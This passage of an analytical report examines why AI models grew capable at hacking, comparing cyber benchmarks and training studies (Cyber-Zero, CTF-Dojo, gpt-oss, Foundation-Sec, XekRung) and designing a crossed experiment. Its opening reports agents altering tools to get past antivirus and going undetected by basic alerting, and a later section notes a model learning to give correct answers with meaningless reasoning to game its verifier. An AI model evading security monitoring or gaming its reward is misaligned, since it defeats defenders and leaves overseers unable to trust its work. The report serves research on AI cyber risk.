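*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) added some defenses. Its eight simulated networks contain 156 machines, and some have antivirus software or a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity. GPT-5.5 did best, reaching 31.7% of its targets on average, or 46.3% with detailed hints. When antivirus software removed an agent's tools, the agent could alter them and regain access. But agents also repeatedly set off honeypots (fake systems that exist to expose intruders) and left warnings in the logs. The score counts only the machines an agent controls, so an agent could score well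 even if it triggered every alarm.

In AISI's exercise on its own cloud platform, a basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing the autonomous agent did. More advanced monitoring flagged some of its actions, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials, so an agent's stealth depends heavily on the monitoring in place.

Irregular's nearly flat evasion scores fit the verifiability explanation, since stealth is hard to check. They also fit the commercial demand explanation, because ordinary customers have little reason to pay for an AI that hides from security teams. Or developers may have avoided training evasion because it is dangerous.

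### Rating the cases

The ratings below are the author's judgement, not measurements. "Strong" means that AI beat skilled people or solved nearly all of a demanding test.

| Case | Checks | Published examples | Overlap with programming | Commercial demand | Bug-finding money | AI's results | What the case suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | High | High | Medium | Low | Low | Strong | Supports checks and published examples; against demand and bug-finding money |
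| Formal proof | High | Low | High | Low | Low | Unclear | Little, because the problems were unsolved |
| Persuasion | Low | High | Low | Medium | Low | Strong | Supports published examples; against checks and transfer |
| Legal work | Low | Medium | Low | High | Low | Mixed | Supports checks; against demand |
| Compiled programs | High | Low | High | Low | Medium | Strong | Supports checks and transfer; against published examples |
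| Smart contracts | High | High | High | Low | Medium | Strong | Supports checks, published examples and transfer; against demand |
| Industrial control systems | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Mixed | Weak support for checks and published examples |
| Deceiving people | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Not measured | Nothing yet |
| Staying undetected | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Mixed | Weak support for checks, transfer and demand |

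### Why the comparison cannot settle the question

These ratings can easily support different conclusions, as a crude scoring rule shows. Suppose each explanation predicts strong results wherever its cause is rated "High" and mixed results everywhere else. Seven cases remain after excluding formal proof and deceiving people, where the results are unclear or missing. Checks and published examples each predict six of the seven correctly, overlap with programming predicts five, money for bug-finding three, and commercial demand two.

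Changing one rating would break the tie between the two leading explanations, checks and published examples, by giving one of them a perfect record. The checks explanation is wrong only about persuasion, where someone could reasonably rate checks "High" because participants gave numerical scores. The published-examples explanation is wrong only about compiled programs, where someone could just as reasonably argue that decompiled code is close enough to ordinary C. Nobody has tested AI at deceiving people, but counting the missing score as a poor result would give all five explanations another correct prediction.

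A more flexible formula would make the problem worse. One could give every cause its own weight and add them up:

result = a + b₁ × checks + b₂ × published examples + b₃ × overlap + b₄ × demand + b₅ × bug-finding money.

That means choosing six numbers to fit seven results, so the formula could nearly match almost any results, including invented ones. Several causes also tend to occur together. For example, compiled programs and smart contracts both have checks and overlap with programming. When causes occur together, shifting weight from one to another can have little effect on the fit.

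The comparison counts against the simplest commercial explanation, that AI improves most in the fields with the most paying customers. It cannot rule out a broader version, that coding revenue paid for general models that were better at almost everything. Most of these tests used the same few model families, so one advance in reasoning could have raised the scores in mathematics, persuasion and hacking together.

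## Training experiments that vary one cause at a time

Training experiments can separate causes that usually occur together. A researcher takes copies of one model, trains them differently and gives them all the same test, so the difference in training should explain any difference in scores. The main published experiments use open models far weaker than Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra. They are therefore better evidence of whether a type of training works than of how much it contributed to the rise in ability between 2024 and 2026.

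### Practice attempts made from write-ups

A write-up of a CTF challenge usually explains the solution but leaves out most of the commands, error messages and dead ends. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, simulated these missing steps without running any of the challenges. They collected 6,188 public write-ups of 4,610 challenges, leaving out competitions that appear in their tests. For each write-up they used two copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model. One copy played the contestant and saw only what a real contestant would see. The other played the computer and made up plausible output for each command. This second copy could see the write-up and the flag, and could give a short hint when the contestant was stuck.

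Zhuo and colleagues kept an attempt only if it ended with the right flag, had the right format and was judged by another model to match the write-up. After they dropped the longest attempts, 9,464 remained. They used these for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

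Nobody checked whether the commands would have worked on a real machine, so any gain must come from the write-ups, from what DeepSeek-V3 already knew, or from practice at working step by step with a command line.

### Practice attempts confirmed by running them

The same team then built CTF-Dojo, a collection of 658 working challenges from a teaching archive at Arizona State University. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an expert can need up to an hour to get one old challenge running again, while the team's automatic system took half a second on average. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder then attempted the challenges on real software, and a verifier confirmed the flags. The models solved 274 challenges, and the researchers kept at most two successful attempts at each, leaving 486 for fine-tuning the same three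 Qwen3 models.

Both studies tested the models on 323 challenges: 91 at high-school level, 192 at university level and 40 from professional contests. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of solved challenges:

| Qwen3 model | Before training | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 simulated attempts) | After CTF-Dojo (486 confirmed attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 43 (13.3%) | 75 (23.2%) | 61 (18.9%) |
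| 14 billion parameters | 65 (20.1%) | 94 (29.1%) | 83 (25.7%) |
| 32 billion parameters | 71 (22.0%) | 108 (33.4%) | 103 (31.9%) |

Both kinds of training clearly helped. Cyber-Zero did better at every model size, but its lead for the largest model was only five challenges, which could easily be due to chance.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Comparing Cyber-Zero with CTF-Dojo does not isolate the effect of published text from that of automatic checks, because Cyber-Zero used 19 times as many attempts, drawn from many more challenges, and CTF-Dojo used a second teacher model. The comparison is still unusually clean in some respects, since both studies used the same starting models, tests and training settings.

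CTF-Dojo also used write-ups. Its teacher models often failed without help, so the researchers added write-ups for 150 of the 658 challenges to the prompt as hints, then removed the hints from the attempts before training. Some of the confirmed attempts therefore exist only because someone had published a solution. The comparison is between a large amount of simulated practice and a small amount of real practice, both of which relied on write-ups.

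Real practice looks better than simulated practice when the amounts of training data are closer. With a tenth of its challenges, or roughly 950 attempts, Cyber-Zero left the 14-billion-parameter model slightly worse on the high-school challenges than before training (58.2% against 60.4%). CTF-Dojo raised the same model to 71.4% with about half as many attempts. One would expect this if some of the simulated output is wrong and teaches bad habits. But the two trained models differ by only 12 challenges on one fairly easy test, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

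The best evidence about write-ups in either study comes from Zhuo and colleagues, who ran six models on CTF-Dojo with and without the hints before any fine-tuning. The average number of solved challenges was 168 without the hints and 217 with them. If all 49 extra solves came from the 150 challenges that had a write-up, the hints raised the success rate on those challenges by about 33 percentage points.

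That result suggests how two of the proposed causes could work together. Write-ups could help a model succeed more often, which would give a verifier more successes to select. But a hint in the prompt helps a model more directly than text from pretraining does, so including write-ups in pretraining could have a much smaller effect.

The quality of the practice environments also affected the results. When the researchers changed details such as port numbers and file locations between attempts, DeepSeek-V3 solved 217 challenges at least once in four tries, up from 156. They think this was partly because a new set-up sometimes repaired a mistake in the old one. If so, a model that seems to lack a skill may be failing because the challenges it practises on are broken.

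### What the trained models learned

Part of the gain probably comes from imitating a stronger model. The largest Qwen3 model solved 108 of the 323 test challenges after one kind of training and 103 after the other, close to the roughly 98 solved by its teacher, DeepSeek-V3. Imitation doesn't explain the whole gain, because the teacher solved only 12 of the university-level challenges, while the trained models solved 26 and 20. The hints, or keeping only successful attempts, must have added something that the teacher didn't show when working alone.

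Some of the gain also has little to do with security. Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM, two models that other researchers had trained to repair software. This is a small experiment on the transfer explanation, because the models had extra practice at programming but none aimed at hacking.

| Model | Solved before security training | Solved after Cyber-Zero training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 10.8% | 16.8% |
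| SWE-agent-LM, 7 billion parameters | 0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM, 32 billion parameters | 12.7% | 26.3% |

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that skill at debugging doesn't transfer to security. The first column supports them, since the models trained on software repair did much worse. The comparison appears to be a direct before-and-after one, because the CTF-Dojo study lists the Qwen2.5 scores as those of Qwen2.5-Coder, the model that SWE-agent-LM started from. (The Cyber-Zero study labels them slightly differently.)

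The second column shows that the software-repair models almost caught up after identical security training. The researchers had also found that the smaller one failed to follow basic instructions, and a model that can't use the test's tools properly will score zero whatever it knows about security. So software training had probably hidden the models' ability more than it had destroyed it, though it hadn't given them an advantage.

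So imitating software repairs did not make these small models better at hacking. That is evidence against the simplest transfer explanation, but it is only weak evidence about models such as Opus 5, whose much broader training could improve their hacking even if narrow imitation doesn't.

Much of the 7-billion-parameter model's rise from 0% to 16.7% must have come from learning to work with the test's tools, which is also a reason for caution in interpreting Cyber-Zero. The Qwen3 models were better at this to begin with, but some of their gain may have the same source. Training them on the same number of DeepSeek-V3 attempts at tasks unrelated to security would be a useful control, but neither study reports one.

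### Reinforcement learning on gpt-oss

Neither study used reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did before it released the open model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker with millions of dollars of computing could make the model. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to train it on 264 CTF challenges that were rated high-school level, rated college level or unrated. The model had a command line, security tools and a web browser that blocked sites with solutions. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for testing.

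The training had little effect. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Without hints, the model never succeeded on five simulated networks, either before or after training. No version of gpt-oss did better than OpenAI's o3 on any of the cyber tests. The researchers also tried supervised examples from a stronger model and had the model pick the best of several possible next steps, but neither method added more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the modified model stayed below the company's "High" level of cyber risk.

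This is the best published evidence against the idea that direct cyber practice is enough. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures they saw to general weaknesses. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. It had already been trained extensively in general agent skills, so they weren't surprised that a little more security practice added so little. This may also explain why supervised examples hardly helped gpt-oss but did help the Qwen3 models, which probably had more left to learn about working as agents.

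There are several reasons to doubt that the result applies to the models of 2026. The most important is the starting success rate, which determines how often practice is useful in the batch formula. Gpt-oss did well on the easiest challenges and failed completely on the networks, so it could learn from only a narrow range of tasks. A stronger model that solves hard tasks one time in ten would get useful batches from them.

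The training set was also small. The researchers acknowledge that it covered only some of the relevant skills and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Brumley's team says it can supply almost 40 times as many environments in a month as OpenAI used here. The tests were also noisy and could have missed a gain of a few points.

General weaknesses may matter less in later models too. Once a model manages its time and tools well, more of its remaining failures should come from weak security skills, which cyber practice can improve. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber improved at exploitation, which fits this pattern, though part of that gain may come from fewer refusals. But stronger models could also have gained so much from general training that cyber practice has even less to add. The 2025 experiment can't show which happened.

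### Models trained on security in stages

Two technical reports each follow a model through every stage of security training. In both, the developer starts with continued pretraining, which trains an already pretrained model on more text from one field. The developer then trains the model on supervised examples and finishes with RLVR.

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cisco trained Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning. Cisco started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 and continued pretraining it on 8 billion tokens of security text. It then trained the model on about two million supervised examples, 26.8% of them about security, and followed this with RLVR, where security made up 39.7% of the data.

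Yang and colleagues isolate the effect of RLVR with an ablation study (a test that leaves out one part of a method to see what it contributes), comparing the model just before that stage with the finished model. Their main results also allow a rougher breakdown that covers the earlier stages. The table compares Cisco's earlier "Instruct" version with Meta's general version and with the new reasoning model. The Instruct version started from the same security-pretrained model as the reasoning model but had different later training.

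| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the type of flaw from its description | 53.1% | 70.4% | 75.3% |
| The same task on more recent flaws | 47.3% | 61.6% | 70.4% |
| Identifying attack techniques in threat reports | 13.2% | 35.8% | 49.1% |
| Security questions requiring several steps | 33.5% | 36.4% | 41.1% |
| General security knowledge (SecBench) | 74.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% |
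| Average of all ten security tests | 60.9% | 67.2% | 71.0% |

The first step added about six points and the second about four, but each step changed more than one thing, so these gains can't be credited to continued pretraining and RLVR alone. Cisco's instruction training differs from Meta's, and the reasoning model was also trained on new supervised examples. The reasoning model also works through each question before answering, which can raise scores without any new security knowledge.

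The results still show that some security skills can improve without an improvement in programming. The security-pretrained model was much better at classifying flaws, but no better at general security questions, perhaps because Llama had already learned most of the general material in its original pretraining. Coding didn't improve either. The reasoning model scored 79.9% on a programming test and the other two scored 82.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

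Alibaba trained XekRung in a similar sequence. According to Alibaba Security AGI Lab's *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), the training used 5 billion tokens of continued pretraining, about 300,000 supervised examples and about 120,000 reinforcement-learning tasks, 70% of them about security. The starting model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 72.0% on 15 security tests, and XekRung averaged 81.0%. The lab writes that every stage contributed, but it publishes scores only for the starting and final models.

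The scores on individual tests are a clue to where the nine points came from. During RLVR, Alibaba rewarded the model on three tasks that also appear in the tests: naming a flaw's type, predicting its severity and identifying attack techniques.

| Group of tests | Number of tests | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that RLVR also trained | 3 | 26 points |
| Multiple-choice questions on cyber threats (CTIBench) | 1 | 33 points |
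| All other tests | 11 | 2 points |

The three tasks used in RLVR training account for 58% of the total gain. This fits the view that RLVR mainly improves performance on the tasks it rewards. But supervised examples covered similar material, so they could have produced much of the gain before RLVR began.

XekRung's gain on CTIBench questions may be partly due to how the models were tested. Alibaba reports a score of 37.6% for Qwen3-8B, whereas Yang and colleagues at Cisco measured 64.9% for a model of the same name. Cisco ran Qwen3 as a reasoning model, which Alibaba may not have done. With Cisco's figure as the starting point, XekRung's overall gain would fall from 9.0 points to 7.2.

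Alibaba's choice of training tasks supports the argument about useful batches. Alibaba excluded tasks on which fewer than 10% or more than 95% of a group of attempts succeeded, because they taught the model too little. Cisco's verifier had a different weakness. It checked only the final answer, and the model learned to give correct answers with empty or meaningless reasoning. Cisco had to add a penalty to stop this.

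Neither report offers much evidence about hacking. The tests are mostly multiple-choice questions and classification tasks, and none requires a working exploit. Cisco's small model matched GPT-5 at naming the type of recent flaws (70.4% against 70.1%), but this doesn't show that it could match GPT-5 at exploiting them. Alibaba trained XekRung on CTF challenges, partly with a method inspired by Cyber-Zero, but has left tests of that skill for later.

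### Taking security text out of pretraining

Adding security text to a finished model is a poor test of the training-data explanation, because the model has already been trained on a great deal of it. A better test would leave the text out from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does this for biology, to study whether filtering pretraining data can build hard-to-remove safeguards into open models. Its appendix, which would be useful in designing a security version, has prompts for rewriting a scientific document as a lecture or an exam while keeping the technical detail. Security knowledge can also move between formats, so a filter that removed only pages labelled as CTF write-ups would miss a lot of it.

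OpenAI has published a partial test in biology. It cut several biology datasets roughly in half when pretraining gpt-oss, but not when pretraining o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues trained both models in the same way not to refuse requests and found that they performed about equally well on biology, so halving the data apparently made little difference.

Removing the security text entirely could still make a large difference. If the same fact appears in a hundred documents, a model can still learn it from fifty. Similarly, the same kinds of software mistake appear in thousands of fixes, so halving the security text might have little effect even if models depend on it heavily. The two models also differ in other ways that could hide an effect.

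A security filter could also make a model worse at programming in general. Removing exploit code and write-ups would leave ordinary programming data mostly intact, but removing every security fix would take out much of it, including examples that teach a model to write correct code. If the filtered model then became worse at hacking, the researcher couldn't tell whether it lacked security knowledge or programming skill.

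### The missing experiment

The published experiments cover several causes, but each either changes more than one thing at once or uses a test that is very different from real hacking.

| Model | Starting model | Security data | Method | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-Zero-32B | Qwen3-32B | 9,464 simulated attempts | Supervised examples | 323 CTF challenges | 22.0% to 33.4% |
| CTF-Dojo-32B | Qwen3-32B | 486 confirmed attempts | Supervised examples | 323 CTF challenges | 22.0% to 31.9% |
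| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | None; software repair only | Supervised examples | 323 CTF challenges | 23.2% to 12.7% |
| Modified gpt-oss | gpt-oss-120b | 264 CTF challenges | Reinforcement learning | Professional CTF challenges | Within the margin of error |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion tokens, then security examples and tasks | All three stages | 10 knowledge and classification tests | 60.9% to 71.0% (compared with Meta's Instruct version) |
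| XekRung-8B | Qwen3-8B | 5 billion tokens, then security examples and tasks | All three stages | 15 knowledge and classification tests | 72.0% to 81.0% |

A crossed experiment would do better. It would train four models, one for each combination of pretraining (with or without security write-ups) and later training (with or without RLVR on cyber tasks).

1. Pretrain two models from scratch on the same data, except that one has no security write-ups or exploit code. Replace the missing text with the same amount of other technical text, so that both models use the same computing budget.
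2. Give both models the same supervised examples and the same RLVR on ordinary programming, then check that they score equally well on coding.
3. Make two copies of each model. Train one copy with RLVR on cyber tasks, and spend the same amount of computing on non-cyber tasks for the other.
4. Check the coding scores again, because extra programming practice could give the non-cyber copies an advantage.
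5. Test all four models on flaws that became public after the training data ended, and score discovery and exploitation separately.

It may be impossible to match the models on both coding skill and computing used. If the filtered model codes slightly worse, more practice would close the gap but exceed the computing budget. The researcher could then report the results both at equal skill and at equal computing.

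The main obstacle is that pretraining a leading model even once is extremely expensive. Small models are affordable but may fail for the same reason that limited gpt-oss. Before security training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved only 2 of the 40 professional challenges. If all four models score near zero, researchers will learn nothing about how the causes interact. Easier tests would help, since the same Qwen3 model solved 38 of the 91 high-school challenges, but they would be less like the hacking that needs explaining.

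### How to divide the credit

Suppose someone ran the experiment and got these success rates on exploitation. The numbers are invented.

| | No cyber RLVR | Cyber RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| No write-ups in pretraining | 5% | 8% |
| Write-ups in pretraining | 10% | 40% |

By themselves, write-ups add 5 points and RLVR adds 3. If the effects simply added up, the model with both would score 5 + 5 + 3 = 13%. It scores 40%, so the remaining 27 points come from the combination. Statisticians call this the interaction:

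interaction = 40 − 10 − 8 + 5 = 27 points.

The interaction remains large even if the effects are multiplied rather than added. Write-ups alone double the 5% success rate and RLVR alone multiplies it by 1.6, so multiplying the effects would predict only 5% × 2 × 1.6 = 16%. A plausible reason is that write-ups raise the success rate enough to give RLVR successful attempts to reinforce.

How much of the total 35-point gain each cause deserves depends on the order in which one adds them. Write-ups are worth 5 points if they come first and 32 if they come second. RLVR is worth 3 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second. An even-handed split takes the average over both orders, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value:

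credit to write-ups = (5 + 32) / 2 = 18.5 points

credit to RLVR = (3 + 30) / 2 = 16.5 points.

These add up to the full gain of 35 points, but they don't show the most useful fact in the table, that neither cause achieves much without the other. Dropping write-ups would lower the finished model's score by 32 points, or 91% of the gain, and dropping RLVR would lower it by 30, or 86%. Someone who favored either cause could therefore use one of these figures to argue that it explains nearly all of the gain.

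The experiment would also need a large test, because the interaction combines four success rates, each with its own sampling error. With 40 independent tasks and one attempt at each, the 95% margin of error on the 27-point interaction would be about 21 points. With 100 tasks, it would be about 13. At similar success rates, distinguishing a 5-point interaction from zero would take roughly 700 tasks. Training runs also vary, so the researcher would ideally repeat the whole experiment.

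### What laboratories could disclose instead

Leading developers could provide useful evidence without running the full experiment, because they already save and test versions of a model during training. The most useful disclosures would be:

- scores on the same cyber tests after pretraining, supervised examples, RLVR on ordinary programming and any RLVR on cyber tasks, with discovery and exploitation separate;
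- the share of data and computing that each stage spent on security, and whether that share includes CTF challenges, vulnerability repair and security fixes in ordinary code;
- the number of cyber training environments, and how often the model succeeded in them at the beginning and end of training;
- the results of any smaller experiments in which the developer removed security data or cyber tasks.

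Cisco and Alibaba already publish some of these shares for their small models, so disclosure is possible. A leading developer may have stronger reasons for secrecy, since rivals could learn from its training recipe. But they would learn much less from a single percentage and a table of scores than from the training data or methods.

Scores from early stages would need careful interpretation. A model that has only been pretrained may know a lot about security but be unable to use the test's tools, as the 0% score of the smaller SWE-agent-LM shows. Developers could reduce this problem by briefly training every version to use the tools before testing it.

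Comparing scores after each training stage would also give too much credit to the last stage. In the invented example, the model would score 5% without either cause, 10% after adding write-ups and 40% after adding RLVR. RLVR would seem to have produced 30 of the 35 points gained, though it adds only 3 points to a model that has never read a write-up. But if cyber RLVR raised a model's exploitation score by only two points after all its other training, direct practice could not explain much of that model's skill.
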